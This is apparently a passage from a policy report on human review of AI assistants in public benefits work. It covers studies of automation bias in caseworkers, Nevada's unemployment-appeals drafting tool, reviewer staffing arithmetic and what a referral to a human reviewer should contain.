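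Both rates are much lower than the damage on easy SNAP questions would suggest. A likely reason is that an easy identification task contains the evidence needed to reject wrong advice, whereas a caseworker can't tell from a SNAP question alone whether a deduction rule has an exception. If so, showing reviewers the text of the rule should help more than telling them to be vigilant.

Officials also use advice selectively. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. This may be sensible, but it means the score helps least in doubtful cases, which an assistant would refer most often. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, gave caseworkers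 in public employment agencies predictions of how long each job seeker would stay unemployed, hoping they would put more effort into those at risk of a long spell. The caseworkers believed the predictions enough to change what they did, but not in the intended way.

Selective use of advice can be unfair as well as inefficient. In Dutch experiments about assessing teachers, participants trusted an algorithm no more than a human expert. But they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either source, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Civil servants tested soon after the childcare benefits scandal did not show this bias, perhaps because the scandal had made them alert to it. A reviewer with such a bias would correct an assistant's mistakes for some claimants and accept the same mistakes for others.

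The most encouraging evidence comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a pre-registered experiment that randomly gave some workers access to an algorithm when they decided which reports to investigate. The January 2025 version of the paper reported that access reduced child injuries by 29 percent. Workers with access looked harder at other information the tool emphasised, instead of simply following its score, and they directed investigations to children at greater risk whatever the algorithm had predicted. Grimon and Mills's estimates suggest that workers using the algorithm did better than the algorithm would have done alone.

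*Routinized Deference* (2025) reports a less encouraging result from US child protection data covering 2010 to 2023. After agencies adopted screening algorithms, the number of investigations did not rise, but a substantially smaller share of them confirmed abuse or neglect. The paper's explanation is that staff who are short of time default to the algorithm's recommendation. Other changes in those agencies could have had the same effect, so the randomised result deserves more weight. Both findings can be true if an algorithm's help improves decisions when workers have time to think about it and makes them worse when they don't.

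### Ben Green's objection

Canadian and European rules require human involvement in many serious decisions without requiring proof that the human catches errors. Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people are mostly unable to do the job the policies give them. He also thinks the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check helps governments adopt faulty tools and shifts blame to front-line staff when the tools fail.

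Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then examine the justification and evidence before the agency went ahead.

His pessimism fits the Los Angeles experiment better than the Colorado trial or the child protection experiment, in which people did add something. But his remedy suits all three, since nobody could have predicted the results from a policy of having a human review every case. The main drawback is the staff time required. Colorado had to take adjudicators off live claims to run its trial, and its backlog limited how many it could spare.

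An agency may want an official involved for accountability even if she is no more accurate than the assistant, but it shouldn't also count on her to catch errors.

### Telling the reviewer how unsure the assistant is

Showing reviewers how confident the assistant is might help them tell good advice from bad, but the results so far are mixed. Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues tested this in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), with 404 people who answered medical questions using a fictional AI search engine. When its replies began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and got more answers right. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. The participants were members of the public, so officials who see the phrase many times a day may respond differently.

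Gosciak and colleagues recommend more research on well-calibrated confidence scores, but they note that such scores may not improve accuracy if people and models make similar mistakes. A reviewer who sees a score of "60 percent" on the answer about the aunt's gift has reason to doubt it, but the score doesn't help her find the right answer.

General warnings look less promising. Gosciak and colleagues found limited evidence in earlier research that they work, and a warning can reduce trust in correct advice as well. A banner that reads "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every reply, so it doesn't help a caseworker choose which ones to check. It might have lowered the scores of the people in Los Angeles, who already ignored a good deal of correct advice.

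A quotation from the policy manual may help more, because the reviewer can check the answer against it. The same researchers are now testing citations. They caution that checking takes time and motivation, and almost 37 percent of their participants failed a test of whether they were reading instructions carefully.

### Nevada's appeals tool

Nevada is trying human review on high-stakes decisions. When the pandemic closed its hotels and casinos in 2020, new unemployment claims rose from the usual 20,000 a week to 200,000, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* reports that the state's employment department still had more than 10,000 outstanding appeals four years later, about 1,500 of them from the pandemic. In August 2024 the state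 approved a contract with Google for a tool to draft rulings on appeals.

A human referee still holds the hearing. The tool then reviews the hearing record and documents, retrieves relevant state law and drafts a ruling, which the referee must approve. It also draws on previous appeals, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI will help decide whether unemployed workers get benefits*. Because the referee heard the witnesses before seeing the draft, she has more to compare it with than a reviewer who starts from a summary.

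Department officials told Route Fifty in May 2025 that the tool had made the process four times quicker. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the department's entry for an industry award, reported that turnaround time had fallen by up to 75 percent. But in early 2026 the department was still testing the tool on old appeals and planned to start using it within weeks, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, so the speed figures are very unlikely to describe routine use. In testing, the tool had sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed some of the documents, but the department's director says these faults have been fixed.

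Officials say the tool can produce a ruling in five minutes, while a person takes between ten minutes and several hours. Human review adds another 10 to 30 minutes, so the tool saves a lot of time on a three-hour case but none on a ten-minute one. The saving also depends on the referee not redoing the work. If the tool has overlooked a document, she will notice only if she remembers it from the hearing or rereads the file, and rereading the file is most of the work the tool was meant to save her.

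The contract requires a 90 percent success rate, meaning that state workers judge the tool's decision to be correct nine times out of ten. One wrong ruling in ten is a lot for someone with no wages, and the department wants to do somewhat better. Reviewers who defer to the tool will also inflate its success rate. To avoid this, the department could have a referee decide a sample of appeals before seeing the tool's drafts, then compare the two. If they disagreed in 12 percent of the sample but referees changed only 3 percent of drafts in ordinary work, the review would catch at most a quarter of the disagreements.

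In *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, the consultant Bryan Driscoll predicts that review will become a formality, because a referee who keeps rejecting drafts knows she is slowing down a process that her director has publicly championed. Driscoll offers no evidence from Nevada, and little seems to exist. In *Lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI*, Lyle (September 2026) reported that the department had begun using the technology for appeals, but that no one had reviewed cases where it failed or where automation bias may have played a part. Lawmakers said they had heard of people who tried to reach a human during an appeal and couldn't. They plan to take up an oversight bill in the session that begins in February 2027.

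### How many referrals can an office handle?

Nevada sends every draft to a human, but an office that refers only some of its cases has to decide how many its reviewers can handle. If the office handles 10,000 cases a week, the assistant refers 15 percent of them, and each referral takes 30 minutes to review, then review takes 750 hours a week. That requires 20 people working 37.5 hours each, with no holidays, training or other duties. If the assistant refers 30 percent, the office needs 40 people.

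An office with 20 reviewers and a 30 percent referral rate falls behind by 1,500 cases a week. After ten weeks, 15,000 cases are waiting. The reviewers would need another ten weeks to clear them, even if referrals returned to 15 percent of new cases and the office found other staff to handle those. At the average SNAP benefit of $187 a month per person, someone who lives alone, isn't already receiving SNAP and joins the back of that queue would miss about $430 during the wait, and a family would miss more.

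Reviewing every referral quickly can catch fewer errors than reviewing only the most doubtful ones properly, though managers will be tempted to shorten the reviews. Suppose the 3,000 weekly referrals contain 600 errors, 450 of them in the half that the assistant is least sure about. Reviewers catch 80 percent of errors when they spend half an hour per case and 50 percent when they spend a quarter of an hour. In 750 hours, they can review everything quickly and catch 300 errors, or review the doubtful half properly and catch 360. Quick reviews would be better only if they caught more than 60 percent of errors. An assistant that refers too many cases can therefore let more mistakes through, as well as causing delay. Reviewers should still put terminations ahead of slightly more doubtful address changes.

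The assistant may not free up enough staff to do the reviewing. The Roosevelt Institute's *AI and Government Workers* cites a survey in which more than 75 percent of workers said AI had made parts of their job harder and added to their workload in at least one way. In Colorado, the tool saved adjudicators no measurable time.

### What waiting does to people

Delay harms some claimants' health and leads others to give up their claims. *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) describes Marie Noon, a Michigan woman who was eligible for Medicaid but didn't get it in 2025 because of an error in the state's benefits system. The state reversed the denial only after months of pushback. Noon is a former bank manager and good with technology, but she wanted to give up several times. People with less experience of paperwork presumably do give up, and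 an office that measures only the length of its queue won't distinguish their abandoned claims from resolved ones.

Magesh and colleagues cite two larger examples. As of 2017, injured US veterans waited an average of five to seven years for a decision on a disability appeal, and an estimated 7 percent died while waiting. During the pandemic, the share of unemployment payments that arrived on time fell from 90 percent to 52 percent. These delays show what happens when more cases need human attention than staff can handle, though AI referrals did not cause them.

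An office can reduce the harm without hiring anybody by changing the order of the queue. If 300 of each week's 1,500 referrals concern families who receive nothing while they wait, the 20 reviewers can handle those cases in one day. Taking them first keeps the families' wait to about a day, however long the rest of the queue is. The other claimants wait somewhat longer, which does little harm if they are still being paid. The assistant can identify which cases should go first, as long as the office tells it to check whether payments have stopped.

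### What a referral should contain

How long a review takes depends partly on what the reviewer receives. "Please check this case" makes her start from the beginning. A useful referral states the open question, sets out the evidence on both sides and says what would settle it. For the aunt's gift, it might read:

> Is the $200 that the claimant received on 3 June a gift or a loan? A gift counts as income, which would put the household $50 over the limit and end its whole benefit. A loan doesn't count. The claimant wrote "gift from aunt" on her form, but in a phone call on 10 June she told a caseworker that she would pay the money back in September. Nobody has asked the aunt, and a short signed statement from her would settle the question. The benefit is due to stop on 30 June.

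The reviewer can see at once that the doubt is about a fact, not the rule, and that a phone call will probably help more than another hour with the file. She knows from the deadline how soon she has to act. She also has the claimant's words from the form and the date of the earlier phone call, so she can check both records instead of trusting the assistant's account of them.

The Colorado tool already did something like this. It looked for points where the worker's and the employer's accounts differed, claims that needed more detail, and facts that might decide the case, then drafted questions for whichever side could answer them. An assistant could attach such questions to a referral so the reviewer only has to edit and send them. If the assistant instead sent them to the claimant as soon as it found the conflict, the answer might arrive before the reviewer opened the file.

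The sample leaves out the assistant's guess. In Los Angeles, even a guess with a 60 percent chance of being right would have helped caseworkers on hard questions, but on easy ones it would have led many of them to the wrong answer. A wrong guess is likely to do more harm when the reviewer is a policy specialist who usually gets these cases right than when she is a new recruit. The software could work for both by showing the assistant's answer only after the reviewer has entered her own, and asking her to look again if they differ. This requires a second look in some cases, but it also gives the office a record of how often their independent answers differ.

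When it is unclear what a rule means, the referral should go to the policy unit instead and include the number of cases that depend on the answer, so that the unit can judge how much time to spend on it.
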